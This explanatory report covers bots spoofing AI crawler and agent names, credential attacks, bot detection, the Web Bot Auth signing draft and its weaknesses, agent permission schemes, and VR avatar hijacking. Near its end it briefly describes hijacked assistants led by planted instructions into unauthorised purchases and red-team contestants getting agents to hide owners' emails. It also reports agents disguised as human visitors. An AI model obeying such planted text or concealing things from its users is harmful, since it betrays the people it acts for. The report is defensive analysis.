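Many sites block automated visitors, slow them down or give them a puzzle to solve, but owners have reasons to exempt AI companies. Siefker (2026), in *What the Rest of the Industry Isn't Telling You*, compares AI companies' crawlers to Google's, since a business that blocks them won't appear in the answers that AI assistants give to possible customers. Siefker is a sales executive at Cequence, which sells protection against bots. DataDome, a competitor, calls a trusted agent's name a "hall pass" for bots that copy prices, try passwords or test stolen payment cards.

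When a bot poses as another program, its options depend on what the site allows the real program to do. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* and Akamai, a company that delivers web pages for others, both distinguish programs that collect pages in bulk from those that act on a user's request.

| Visitor | What it does on a site | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Collects pages in bulk to train models or build a search index | GPTBot, ClaudeBot |
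| Fetcher | Opens a page because a user has just asked an assistant something | ChatGPT-User, Perplexity-User |
| Browser agent | Uses a real browser to carry out a task, which can include signing in and buying | Meta's Muse, ChatGPT's cloud browser |

Crawlers and fetchers only need to read pages. Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* (2025) points out that agents completing transactions also need permission to send data to the site. A bot that passes for one of these agents may therefore reach the login form or the checkout.

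It is harder to say how often a false name is what gets a bot into a website. The trade news site PPC Land reports that DataDome sent requests under a false assistant name to 698,214 websites, and that 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged them. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in another DataDome test, 65.3% of 21,491 popular websites let all ten test bots through. A bot gains nothing from a false name on those sites, so the 79.7% overstates how often the false name got a request through.

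### Scrapers posing as ChatGPT

*AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), an early measurement, reports that 5.7% of requests using the names of 16 AI crawlers and fetchers were spoofed. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, based the figure on two weeks of its customers' traffic in July 2025.

Nearly all the false requests used one name, ChatGPT-User, which belongs to OpenAI's fetcher. HUMAN Security counted just over 2 million false requests a day across all 16 names, and about 2.0 million of them used ChatGPT-User. That name also had 10.1 million real requests a day, so 16.5% of its requests were false.

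HUMAN Security suspects that fetchers make a good disguise because site owners often welcome them. Fetchers' visits also depend on when users ask questions, so irregular traffic looks normal. The impostors mostly copied content in bulk. They copied one luxury property listing more than 54,000 times from a single site, possibly for rival estate agents.

HUMAN Security identified the false requests by comparing their IP addresses with the list OpenAI publishes for its fetcher. The false requests came from addresses that were not on the list, though some were very close to listed ones. A site that checked only who owned the network would have accepted nearly all of them, because they came from Microsoft's cloud, where all the fetcher's addresses are.

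The three neighbouring addresses that HUMAN Security gives as examples all end in zero. Some logging software replaces the last part of an address with zero for privacy, which could make OpenAI's real requests appear to come from neighbouring addresses. However, the false traffic stayed level at about 2 million requests a day while the real traffic rose and fell with use, which suggests a separate source.

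Other impostors kept changing IP addresses. One campaign against a customer's blog about AI sent more than 7,000 requests a day under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity fetchers. It used over 10,000 addresses and sent an average of ten requests from each, so a limit on requests per address would not have stopped it.

### Scanners looking for passwords and keys

By 2026, some bots posing as AI agents were looking for credentials. GreyNoise, a security company that records scanning through sensors across the internet, studied requests received between 28 July and 23 August under six AI names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The requests came from 824 addresses. The scanners requested files in which applications keep database passwords, cloud keys and private keys.

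GreyNoise checked every address against the lists the four companies publish, and none matched. Over the same period, thousands of sessions under the name ClaudeBot came from Anthropic's published addresses. The false ClaudeBot string was identical to the real one, so a site that checked only the name could not have told them apart.

The impostors also never requested robots.txt, the file that lists a site's rules for crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested it more than any other file, in 12% of its traffic, and never requested a credential file. Real crawlers keep a copy of robots.txt, so a single visit without a request for it is weak evidence that a crawler is fake. GreyNoise recommends watching a crawler for several days before drawing a conclusion.

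GreyNoise linked the 824 addresses through a client fingerprint, a summary of how a program composes its web requests. Over 90 days, the same fingerprint appeared with more than 1,500 user agent strings, most of them copied from ordinary browsers. The six AI names appeared in almost equal numbers, which suggests that a program was working through a list. One of the six was Google-Extended, a term site owners use in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training. No Google crawler identifies itself by that name, so all 263,849 sessions that used it were spoofed.

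Blocking the scanners by network would have been hard because the 824 addresses were in 795 separate networks. The fingerprint alone is also a poor basis for blocking. GreyNoise recommends using it for investigations and advises sites to let a crawler in only if its published address also matches.

GreyNoise saw only the requests, so it doesn't know whether any website handed over a file. A security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr got closer to observing a theft by running decoy servers with a colleague. The servers, described in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), offered files with Amazon cloud credentials. The credentials gave access to nothing but raised an alarm when someone tried to use them.

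On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of these credentials. Within ten seconds it tried to run the cheapest language model that Amazon sells with them, and Amazon refused all 19 requests. The same scanner returned from other machines over the next few days and used between 43 and 473 false names in each run, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and GrokBot. It also searched the places where Claude, Cursor and other AI tools keep their keys. All its machines were in Google's cloud, so anyone who compared their addresses with those published by xAI, which runs the real GrokBot, would have noticed the deception.

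The quick test of a model suggests that the attacker was interested in LLMjacking, although hrbrmstr says they could also have been planning to resell the keys or looking for other access. Decoys like these can't be used to measure how often real sites lose credentials.

Two more companies reported such scanners in October. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one operator who posed as 32 AI bots to look for credentials at 48% of affected organisations. That percentage covers only the organisations Cequence counted as affected, so it doesn't show how common the scanner was among websites in general. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that the scanner looked for private keys and cloud configuration files.

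Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than 6 million requests under AI names for credentials and other private files, all in a single day according to Fastly's blog. Fastly delivers and protects other companies' websites, so it sees far more traffic than a few decoys. In both October cases, the files the bots requested are good evidence that the names were false, because AI crawlers read pages and have no use for private keys. GreyNoise, Cequence and Fastly may have recorded some of the same operators, so adding up their numbers would be misleading.

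### Stolen passwords under an agent's name

In one week of October 2026, a bot using the name of a popular consumer AI agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times, an average of about 41 visits a minute. The bot was credential stuffing, which means trying large numbers of stolen usernames and passwords on a site in the hope that some people have used the same password there. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the case from Cequence's data.

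The bot's behaviour exposed it, because every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. An agent working for a real customer would normally look at products and sign in successfully at least sometimes. The errors also suggest that the attackers didn't get into any accounts during those visits. It is unclear how many of the stolen passwords were still valid, because an error can mean either that the password was wrong or that the site refused the request.

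Cequence compared this attack with 281,627 genuine agent visits that it had counted across five industries in mid-October:

414,210 ÷ 281,627 ≈ 1.47

The false agent therefore made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents in the sample combined. This figure compares one attack on one marketplace with a sample from several industries, so it does not mean that 60% of all agent traffic is false. It shows how easily one attacker can outnumber the real agents that a security company sees.

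The difference is larger for sensitive actions. In 85% of the genuine visits in Cequence's sample, the agent only read pages or compared products. In about one in seven, or roughly 40,000 visits, it went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. The false agent made about ten times that many visits to the marketplace's sign-in page.

Cequence advises sites to treat as an abuser any visitor that only tries to sign in and always fails, whatever name it gives. This rule catches crude attacks, but a more careful attacker could have the bot look at some products between attempts, although that would make the attack slower and more expensive.

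### Detecting bots by behaviour

Conventional bot detection examines a visitor's address, the details of its requests and the way its browser runs a small test program. Behavioural detection looks at what the visitor does over a whole session. Cequence argues for behavioural detection by citing a case in which it blocked 3.51 million login attempts against a large consumer platform in 31 days. About 82% of this traffic scored below 50 on a scale of the system's confidence that a visitor was a bot, which was too low to trigger conventional detection (Harrell, 2026, *When AI Agents Become Bots*).

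The main clue was how the software handled cookies, small pieces of data that a site gives to a browser and receives back with later requests. A person's browser normally loads some of the site's pages before login and collects cookies from them, but this software sent the login details directly. Cequence attributes 3.09 million of its blocks, or 88%, to this difference. The software's users tried ten different user agent strings, moved to other servers and finally controlled a real browser, but Harrell says none of this worked.

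The 82% figure is weak evidence about criminals who pose as AI agents. Harrell writes that the traffic "did not come from a criminal botnet", although Siefker had described the case as a "coordinated attack". It came from a free programming library that AI assistants and home automation systems used to log in for the platform's real users and retrieve their data. The platform had not authorised these logins and had to pay for the extra traffic. It also had reason to worry about automated access to accounts holding health and fitness data.

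Siefker says the defence disrupted no legitimate customers, but people whose assistants could no longer log in might consider themselves disrupted. Cequence could tell from the behaviour that software was logging in, but whether to treat this as an attack depended on the platform's rules. The percentage covers only traffic that Cequence caught, so it doesn't show how many bots its method missed.

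Resemble AI, a company that sells a detector for AI agents, tested its own tool and six others on agents disguised as people. The other six caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of the agents, while Resemble AI's tool caught at least 98.8% (Rijo, 2026, *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*). The company didn't report how many agents it used or how often its tool mistakes people for agents. Without that error rate, the 98.8% figure means little, since a tool that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of agents.

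Companies may also overestimate their ability to spot impostors. Fingerprint, which sells tools for identifying devices, surveyed 300 leaders of US financial firms between June and August 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* that 95% were confident they could tell real AI assistants from false ones, but only 45% said they had detected and stopped false traffic as it happened. In the same survey, 79% said they had found malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. The true share could be higher, because firms can't report impostors they failed to detect.

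### Agents that look like human visitors

In September 2026 a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, and the next day new automated traffic appeared on a big telecom carrier's websites. Pogorelec names neither company. Within three weeks the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed the second login check, looked at bills and put phones in shopping carts. It looked like an ordinary desktop browser to the carrier's systems.

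When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, because people update their computers at different times. In the new stream of traffic, the share using that version rose from almost nothing to about 98% in around 48 hours. This suggests that the stream came from one operator running many browsers in the cloud, who could update them all together. Thousands of separate customers would be unlikely to do so by chance.

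This clue works only for groups of visitors, so the carrier could not have used it to tell whether a particular customer with the new version was a person or an agent. It also became available only when the browser's maker released an update.

Cequence's system rated more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under observation. This was reasonable, since the agent could complete the second login check and did what customers usually do. But a hijacked agent might have looked just as harmless until it changed something important.

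Meta's Muse, another personal agent that launched in September, also appears to websites as a Chrome browser. According to *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026), Arkose Labs, a company that protects logins and checkouts, found that in 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate between July and September, the agent did not disclose an identity that the site could verify. Sites that admit only agents with verified identities would therefore block almost all of these legitimate sessions.

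Looking for suspicious technology has a similar problem. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from an agent called Instinct as medium or high risk because it used methods common among attackers. Yet Arkose linked no session from Instinct or Muse to an attack. The evidence for Muse is limited because, by Abu-Fadel's figures, it was available for only nine days of the period.

Muse's IP addresses can help identify it. In a sample DataDome examined, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from data centres and similar infrastructure, not from home or mobile connections. Most requests only read pages, but 8.9% reached logins, payments, account creation or other forms.

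Some companies have accused AI firms of deliberately disguising their programs. PPC Land reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising crawlers as a standard browser. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million from crawlers that identified themselves as Perplexity's. Amazon is in court with Perplexity over agents that allegedly passed for human users. An agent that uses a real browser will look like an ordinary browser even if its maker doesn't mean to deceive anyone, but in either case site owners lose the ability to keep agents out.

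Cequence suggests letting agents browse freely and adding checks where a mistake could do serious harm, such as at payments or changes to who controls an account. The site then doesn't have to identify every visitor at the start. At those points, it must still confirm that the customer wants the transaction, which requires a check that the agent can't complete alone.

### How common are fake agents?

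Nobody has measured the share of false agents across the whole web. Each company sees only its own sensors or its customers' sites, and it counts any impostor it fails to recognise as a real agent or a person.

Estimates of the share of requests that falsely use an AI agent's or crawler's name differ widely. HUMAN Security found an average of 5.7% across 16 names in 2025. In early 2026, DataDome found the highest rate for PerplexityBot, at nearly 2.4%, according to TechIntelPro, so its average must have been lower. DataDome counted the most false requests under the name of Meta's crawler (16.4 million), followed by ChatGPT-User (7.9 million). These results don't show that spoofing declined, because the two companies have different customers and may have used different tests to identify false requests.

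Estimates of bot traffic also depend on which programs a company counts. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that of 9.8 million visitors in a month, 0.2% were AI agents and 44% were bots. Cloudflare's figure for bots is above 60%. Packer's service detects only programs that can run a web page's code, as a browser does, whereas Cloudflare also counts simpler programs that only download the page. When Packer looked at a type of Cloudflare traffic closer to his own, the bot share fell to 39%. He adds that websites with bot problems are more likely to sign up for either service, so both figures are probably too high for the web as a whole.

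By Packer's count, real browser agents are still so rare that one attack can distort figures for agent traffic. His 0.2% amounts to about 20,000 agents in a month across all his customers' sites. The false agent at Cequence's marketplace made more than 20 times that many visits in a week, although one agent can make several visits.

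## How can a website verify which agent is calling?

Anyone can type a well-known name into a user agent string, so a website has to check something harder to fake. It can look up the visitor's IP address or, if the agent signs its requests, check the signature. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, sets out how automated programs can sign their requests. A valid signature helps identify the agent, but a site that takes bookings or payments also needs to know what the user has allowed the agent to do.

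### Names and addresses

Gary Illyes, who spent years on Google's crawler team, estimated that he could set up a script that looks like Google's crawler in "probably 30 seconds" (Rijo, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*, 2026). Honest agents may also leave their names out of the user agent string. For example, an agent built on the Chromium browser may present itself as Chromium so that pages display correctly (Meunier and Major, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the working draft of Web Bot Auth, 2026).

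The domain name system (DNS) links names such as googlebot.com to numerical IP addresses. In a reverse lookup, the website looks up the name that belongs to a visitor's IP address. For Google's main crawler, that name ends in googlebot.com. This check is weak by itself, because whoever controls a block of addresses chooses the names that a reverse lookup returns, so a forger with such a block can choose a Google name.

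Rijo reports that Google's documentation therefore adds a forward lookup, in which the site looks up the address for the name it has just received. Google controls the DNS records for googlebot.com, so the lookup doesn't return the forger's address and the site can reject the visit. To pass both lookups, a forger would have to change Google's DNS records or take over a machine at an address that already has a Google name.

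Google, Apple, OpenAI and Microsoft's Bing also publish the addresses their crawlers use. Illyes calls the address "the most valuable" signal at present. A forger can't simply put a listed address on a request, because the website's reply would go to the real holder of that address and the connection would never open.

Address lists work less well for smaller operators and for agents that run on rented cloud servers. The cloud company owns the addresses, and Meunier and Major note that little links a published list to the customer currently renting them. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but doing so is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. An assistant like OpenClaw that runs on its owner's home computer has no address worth publishing.

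A website needs only the public key to check an agent's signature, so the agent doesn't have to share a secret password with each site. No operator can agree on passwords with millions of sites, and any site that held a password could leak it.

| Check | What the site compares | What a forger must control |
|---|---|---|
| User agent string | The name in the request | Nothing |
| Reverse DNS lookup | The name registered for the visitor's address | The reverse DNS entries for the forger's own addresses |
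| Reverse and forward lookup | Whether that name leads back to the same address | The real operator's DNS records, or a machine at one of its named addresses |
| Published address list | Whether the visitor's address is on the list | A machine at a listed address, or the list itself |
| Signed request | Whether the signature fits a key the operator has published | The operator's private key, the agent itself, or the web address where the operator publishes its keys |

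### How an agent signs a request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group for Web Bot Auth. A text by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google has been a working group document since 1 September 2026. It builds on an existing standard for signing web messages.

Before an agent can sign anything, its operator creates a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key on its own servers and puts the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on its website.

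In the draft's example, an agent whose operator uses the address signer.example.com requests a page from origin.example.com. It adds three headers, which are lines of information sent along with a web request:

| Header | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address signer.example.com, where the site can find the public key |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts of the request, the creation and expiry times, an identifier for the key and the label "web-bot-auth" |
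| Signature | A string of characters computed from all of this with the private key |

The signed parts are called covered components. Here they are the name of the website and the Signature-Agent header. The two times are 1700000000 and 1700011111, counted in seconds from the start of 1970:

1,700,011,111 − 1,700,000,000 = 11,111 seconds, or about 3 hours and 5 minutes

The site should therefore reject this signature about three hours after the agent created it.

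To produce the signature, the agent's software writes out the covered components and the Signature-Input details line by line, then signs this text with the private key. If someone later changes the website's name, the operator's address or the expiry time, the signature no longer matches.

The site first checks whether it already has this key on file for signer.example.com. If it doesn't, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection. It must not follow a redirect to another address, because the operator of signer.example.com may not control what is there. The key's identifier is a hash of the key, so the site can check that it has picked the right one.

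The site then writes out the same lines from the request it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches them. The request is verified if the signature matches and has not expired, and invalid if the signature doesn't match. If the site can't decide, for example because the directory doesn't load, the request is unverified. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverified result as one clue among others, because a directory can fail whether or not the sender is honest.

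After the first request, the site can cache the directory and check later signatures without fetching it again. In the draft's example, the site may cache the directory for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid Web Bot Auth signature proves that someone holding a key published at the address in the Signature-Agent header signed the covered parts of the request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes the protocol as a way for a website to establish which service sent a request, but this is true only if the site already knows which service uses that address.

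A valid signature doesn't show who runs the agent. A criminal can register a domain that resembles a well-known assistant's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, just as a scammer can publish a validly signed agent card. The signature also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone has authorised its request. Meunier and Major leave all three judgements to the website.

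Signatures also don't stop an operator from abandoning an address with a bad reputation and setting up a new one, so they are better for admitting known agents than for keeping bad ones out. A site gains protection against impostors by admitting only agent.bot.goog, the address Google uses for signed requests, but if it blocks a scraper's address, the same scraper may return under another one the next day.

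### Replay and false attribution

The signature in the example covers the website's name but not the page or the action. Anyone who sees the request can copy its three headers onto a different request to the same site, and the signature will still be valid. In this attack, called a replay, someone could attach a signature made for reading the home page to a login attempt.

Web requests are normally encrypted in transit, so an attacker copying a signature would have to read the request at one end, for example by relaying the site's traffic, having access to its logs, or running malware on the agent's machine. The copied signature works only on that site and only until it expires. It lets the attacker pass as the agent but doesn't give access to the user's account, unless the site mistakenly treats the signature as a login.

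A signature that covers only the site's name complies with Meunier and Major's draft. For a narrower signature, they recommend also covering the page or the method, which shows whether the request reads or submits something. To protect submitted content, the agent has to add and sign a hash of it. They don't require the hash because most automated requests only read pages, and agents would have to hold in memory everything they send to compute it.

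A site can also ask for a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, and reject any signature whose nonce it has seen before. On a large site, many servers would need to share the record of used nonces and update it immediately. The draft makes nonces optional too, and recommends only that signatures expire within 24 hours.

These choices are reasonable for reading public pages, where a replay does the site little harm. For logins and payments, a site should refuse the broad signature and request a narrower one, which the draft allows. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that when speed matters, sites can answer first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the sender's future requests if the check fails. That also suits public pages but would be a poor way to handle a purchase.

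False attribution comes from a mistake in how the site stores keys. Suppose a dishonest operator publishes a key at rogue.example and sends a few ordinary signed requests. The site fetches the key and stores it under the key's identifier alone. The operator then sends a request that names helper.example, an honest company, in the Signature-Agent header, but signs it with the same key. The site looks up the key by its identifier, verifies the signature, and records a visit from helper.example.

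The honest company can't detect this, because the site never fetches the company's directory. Nor can the company prevent it by changing its keys. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key as a pair. A site that does this finds no record of the key for helper.example, so it fetches that company's directory and finds that the key isn't there.

Jonathan Hoyland raised a related risk at a working group meeting in Montréal in November 2025. He warned that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The copier can't sign anything with that public key, though. In the current draft, each signature also covers the address named in the request, so the copier can't relabel the owner's signed requests as their own.

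### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

Anyone who steals the private key can sign requests that are indistinguishable from the operator's. The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can only remove the key from the directory, and sites continue to accept it until their stored copies of the directory expire. If a site fetched the example directory just before the removal, the stolen key could work there for almost another day.

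Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that acts faster. Short lifetimes limit how long a copied signature can be used, but someone who has the key can make a new one. Operators would do better to shorten the time that sites can store the directory, although sites would then fetch it more often. A security chip would make the key harder to steal.

A hijacker doesn't need the key at all, because the operator's software signs a hijacked agent's requests like any others.

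### Which agents sign

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google calls its use of the protocol experimental and signs only some requests from Google-Agent, the name for AI agents that run on its infrastructure. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user agent strings as well. Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from Muse and the crawler Meta-WebIndexer around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. DataDome, which noticed the change, found that few of the requests carried a signature.

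Partial signing gives sites little protection against impostors. A bot posing as Google-Agent can omit the signature, and the site can't reject it for that because many real requests are unsigned too. The site has to fall back on the address list. Once an operator signs every request and announces that it does, a missing signature is good evidence that a request made under its name is fake.

Website owners may not have to write the checks themselves. Google notes that major bot-detection services and companies that deliver web pages for others already support the protocol. This makes adoption easier, but it could also let a few companies decide which agents many sites trust.

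### The dispute over gatekeepers

At the Montréal meeting, several participants questioned whether the working group should pursue this kind of identification at all. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, using a bot to see the prices that an anonymous person would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or block it.

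Alissa Cooper argued that a bot's identity is a poor substitute for information about its behaviour. She expected commercial operators to cope but worried about well-meaning independent ones with little money. Gillmor thought the contest between sites and unwanted bots might continue regardless, in which case the main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Mark Nottingham, who presented the original case for the work, acknowledged that it risked centralisation because established bots would build up reputations that newcomers lack.

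Meunier replied that the proposal was also meant to give bots fair access to the internet. John Levine compared the problem to email spam, where systems for judging senders by reputation are still imperfect after three decades. According to the IETF minutes, David Schinazi, one of the group's chairs, accepted that many people in the room disagreed with its charter.

The charter's promise on this point is weak. An earlier *DRAFT Charter* stated that the design should not create any new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved text in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* says only that the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The charter excludes bot-rating systems, so the group won't produce a central list of good and bad bots, but a private company could still keep one. The charter also set a target of April 2026 for submitting the authentication standard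 for approval, five months before the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft.

Sites already favour operators with published address blocks, which cost far more than the domain name and key needed for signatures. Signatures remove that barrier, so a small, honest crawler operator could use Web Bot Auth to build a reputation and keep it when moving to another cloud.

The objection is stronger for operators who don't sign. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request and has no reason to treat it worse than before, but sites can do so anyway. As more of the well-known agents sign, a site loses fewer useful visitors by blocking all unsigned requests, and a company that protects thousands of sites could make such blocking the default for all of them. So far, too few agents sign for anyone to know whether this will happen.

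Signing can also make people easier to track when an agent represents an individual rather than a company. One example in the draft is an agent at agent.alice.example, Alice's personal domain. Sites could use the domain to recognise Alice on every visit and combine their records about her. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual exposes personal information, and suggest keys that represent a company or a role. Alice would then need a company to sign for her, which would make her more dependent on the large providers that the critics worry about.

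### Anonymous credentials

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes letting a bot prove that someone has vetted it without revealing which bot it is. Rescorla and Barnes fear that identifying bots individually would let government sites block bots that track law enforcement, housing or employment sites block bots that look for discrimination, and shops block price comparison services.

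The bot first registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor checks whether the bot meets its published policy, which might require a registered company or a payment of $100, and issues a signed endorsement if it does. The bot can use the same endorsement at any website that accepts this anchor.

When the bot visits a new site, it sends a zero-knowledge proof instead of the endorsement itself. The proof lets the site confirm that a valid endorsement exists without revealing anything else about it. It includes a code derived from the endorsement, the site's domain and the current period. If the bot tries to use the endorsement twice on one site in the same period, the code repeats and the site can refuse. The code differs between sites, so they can't use it to link the bot's visits.

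The site, or a service working for it, then gives the bot a credential with a limited number of uses. The site can't link the bot's visits through this credential, but the bot loses access once it reaches the limit. Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computing power, so the bot makes one on its first visit and afterwards uses the credential, which takes less.

This design can limit traffic from each bot and separate vetted bots from the rest. A site can't use it to admit or block bots by name, or to audit what a particular bot has done. It also doesn't stop spoofing of a particular agent, because a site that accepts an anonymous credential learns only that an anchor approved the visitor, not whether the visitor is ChatGPT's agent.

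Misuse is also harder to trace. Suppose an anchor charges $100 for registration and a site allows 1,000 requests a day per credential. A scraper that wants 20,000 requests a day could register 20 times for $2,000, if the anchor doesn't notice that the same applicant is behind them all. Rescorla and Barnes also acknowledge that credential stuffing becomes harder to detect when a site can't link the attempts.

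Anchors could become gatekeepers too. Rescorla and Barnes compare them to the certificate authorities that vouch for secure websites, and expect that a large company hosting many sites might run its own. Such an anchor could refuse to register a bot, but it couldn't track an approved bot across sites. A dishonest anchor could recognise each bot by giving it a different key, so outsiders would need a way to check that every bot receives the same one.

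The proposal is at an early stage and warns that it has not had significant security analysis. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave it 40 minutes, the same as the signed version (IETF, 2026). The two could coexist, because an assistant that wants to benefit from its reputation has reason to sign, while a price monitor has reason to stay anonymous. Only the signed version helps against bots that impersonate a well-known agent.

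### From identity to permission

Everyone who uses ChatGPT's agent visits websites under the same identity, so one signature can stand for millions of users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes such agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the website. If one user abuses a site through the agent, the site may have to either tolerate the abuse or block everyone who uses that agent.

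Websites can now use a code called a Hashed User ID to act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). If the code is the same on every site, sites could use it to track a person across the web. A coalition with unnamed members is taking the question of agent identity to the IETF. The charter of the IETF's Web Bot Auth group excludes identifying users.

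Identifying the account still doesn't establish what its owner agreed to, and neither does adding more signatures. In another of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser passed on a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Tom Loosemore (2026) of the consultancy Public Digital proposes three checks before a service does anything of consequence. The service checks the signature of the agent's operator, then whether the user's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and finally whether the action is within the service's own limits. If all three checks succeed, the service acts and issues a receipt. Otherwise it refuses and gives a reason.

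Suppose a woman lets her assistant spend up to €80 on a train ticket to Vienna by Friday. The permission has to reach the railway in a form the assistant can't alter, such as a message signed by her bank or an app on her phone. If a planted instruction makes the assistant order a €500 gift card, the signature from the assistant's operator is still valid, but the permission covers neither the product nor the amount, so the railway refuses the order.

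If the permission's €80 limit applied to each purchase, with no overall total, a hijacker could buy ten tickets for €800 without breaking the rule. A hijacker could also buy a €79 ticket for the wrong day if the permission didn't mention a date. "Book me something sensible" is a normal request to an assistant, but a railway can't enforce it. Loosemore considers the new part of the problem to be turning a person's request into limits that another organisation can check without learning more about the person than it needs.

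A service can cover some of what the permission leaves out by asking the person directly to confirm an unusual or irreversible action before it happens. The request has to go somewhere the agent can't answer it. A code sent to an inbox that the agent reads would prove little, since the agent on the telecom carrier's site completed the second login check itself. Too many requests would also wear people down, as AI Now warned about coding agents.

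A receipt can't prevent the first bad purchase, but it lets the person see what the agent did in their name, challenge it and stop the agent, which may prevent further ones. The receipt should be sent somewhere the agent can't reach, since contestants in Gray Swan's competition got agents to hide important emails from their owners.

Payment companies have made the most progress with such schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops recognise approved agents through signed requests similar to Web Bot Auth's. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a special token, which can have its own limits, instead of the customer's card number. Loosemore considers early payment schemes a sign that a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record can work together. He doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. It may not, because a shop can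 cap or refund a payment, but a health service can't take back a medical history sent to the wrong person.

Loosemore's diagram includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but a service can apply it only to software that identifies itself as an agent. Because many agents look like ordinary customers, he advises services to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a person is at the keyboard. He also advises them to apply spending caps and require fresh confirmation for everyone.

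## How are avatars hijacked and AI assistants faked to people?

A person on a video call usually has only a face, a voice and a name to go by, whereas a website can check a visitor's signature or IP address. Whoever controls an avatar can present all three. An attacker can take over the device or account behind a real avatar, or animate a copy of someone's face. Other criminals publish counterfeit AI assistants for people to install. Researchers have measured attacks on avatars in some detail, mostly with small groups in laboratories. There is much less public evidence on counterfeit assistants.

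### Taking over a headset

A virtual reality (VR) headset fills the wearer's whole view, and wearers have no reliable way to check which app is producing what they see. In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) used this weakness to trap people in an imitation of the headset's interface.

The University of Chicago team built a malicious app containing a copy of the home screen of Meta's Quest headset and imitations of the wearer's apps. A background script waited until the wearer closed an ordinary app, then opened the fake home screen instead of the real one. People expect the scene to change at that moment, so the switch attracts little attention. Every app the wearer then opened was an imitation, and closing it led back to the fake home screen.

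In the imitation browser, the researchers altered a bank transfer. The wearer saw $1 on the page asking for confirmation, but the bank received a request for $5.

The researchers also imitated VRChat, a social platform where people meet as avatars. The imitation captured the victim's login, which they used to run the real VRChat on a second headset. They passed sound between the victim and a friend with a delay of about half a second, and could replace what either said. The friend saw the victim's real account and had a clean headset, so checking either would not have revealed the attack.

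In the main study, the researchers secretly installed the app while 27 people were trying out a headset. All 27 typed their university ID into the imitation browser, and only one, who used VR every day, voiced suspicion. After the researchers explained the attack, 14 recalled small differences, such as a different cursor size, but all except the daily user had assumed they were glitches.

A second study tested whether people would notice that the speech of someone they were talking to had been faked. Twelve people talked in VRChat with an interviewer. The researchers first relayed the interviewer's live speech, then replaced it with recordings. Ten participants suspected nothing. The two who became suspicious were among the four who spoke with the interviewer every day. One had asked for a question to be clarified and got no reply, and the other found a recording too impersonal. Close colleagues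 may therefore be harder to deceive than the overall result suggests, at least with recordings, which can't respond to them.

The success rate in the main study is probably higher than a criminal would achieve, because participants had borrowed the headset for an experiment and, as the expert said, had little reason to investigate oddities. The attack also relied on permission to control the headset over Wi-Fi and on developer mode, a setting that lets owners install apps from outside the official store. Turning developer mode off blocks this route. An attacker would then have to get an app with a false exit button into the official store, and could not watch what the wearer does in other apps.

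### Speaking in another user's place

In *Omniscience for the Masses*, Mengascini, Aurelio and colleagues (2026) replaced a user's voice without installing malware on anyone's headset. VRChat and the games platform Roblox let ordinary users build virtual worlds for others to visit, and the builder's scripts control much of what visitors see and hear.

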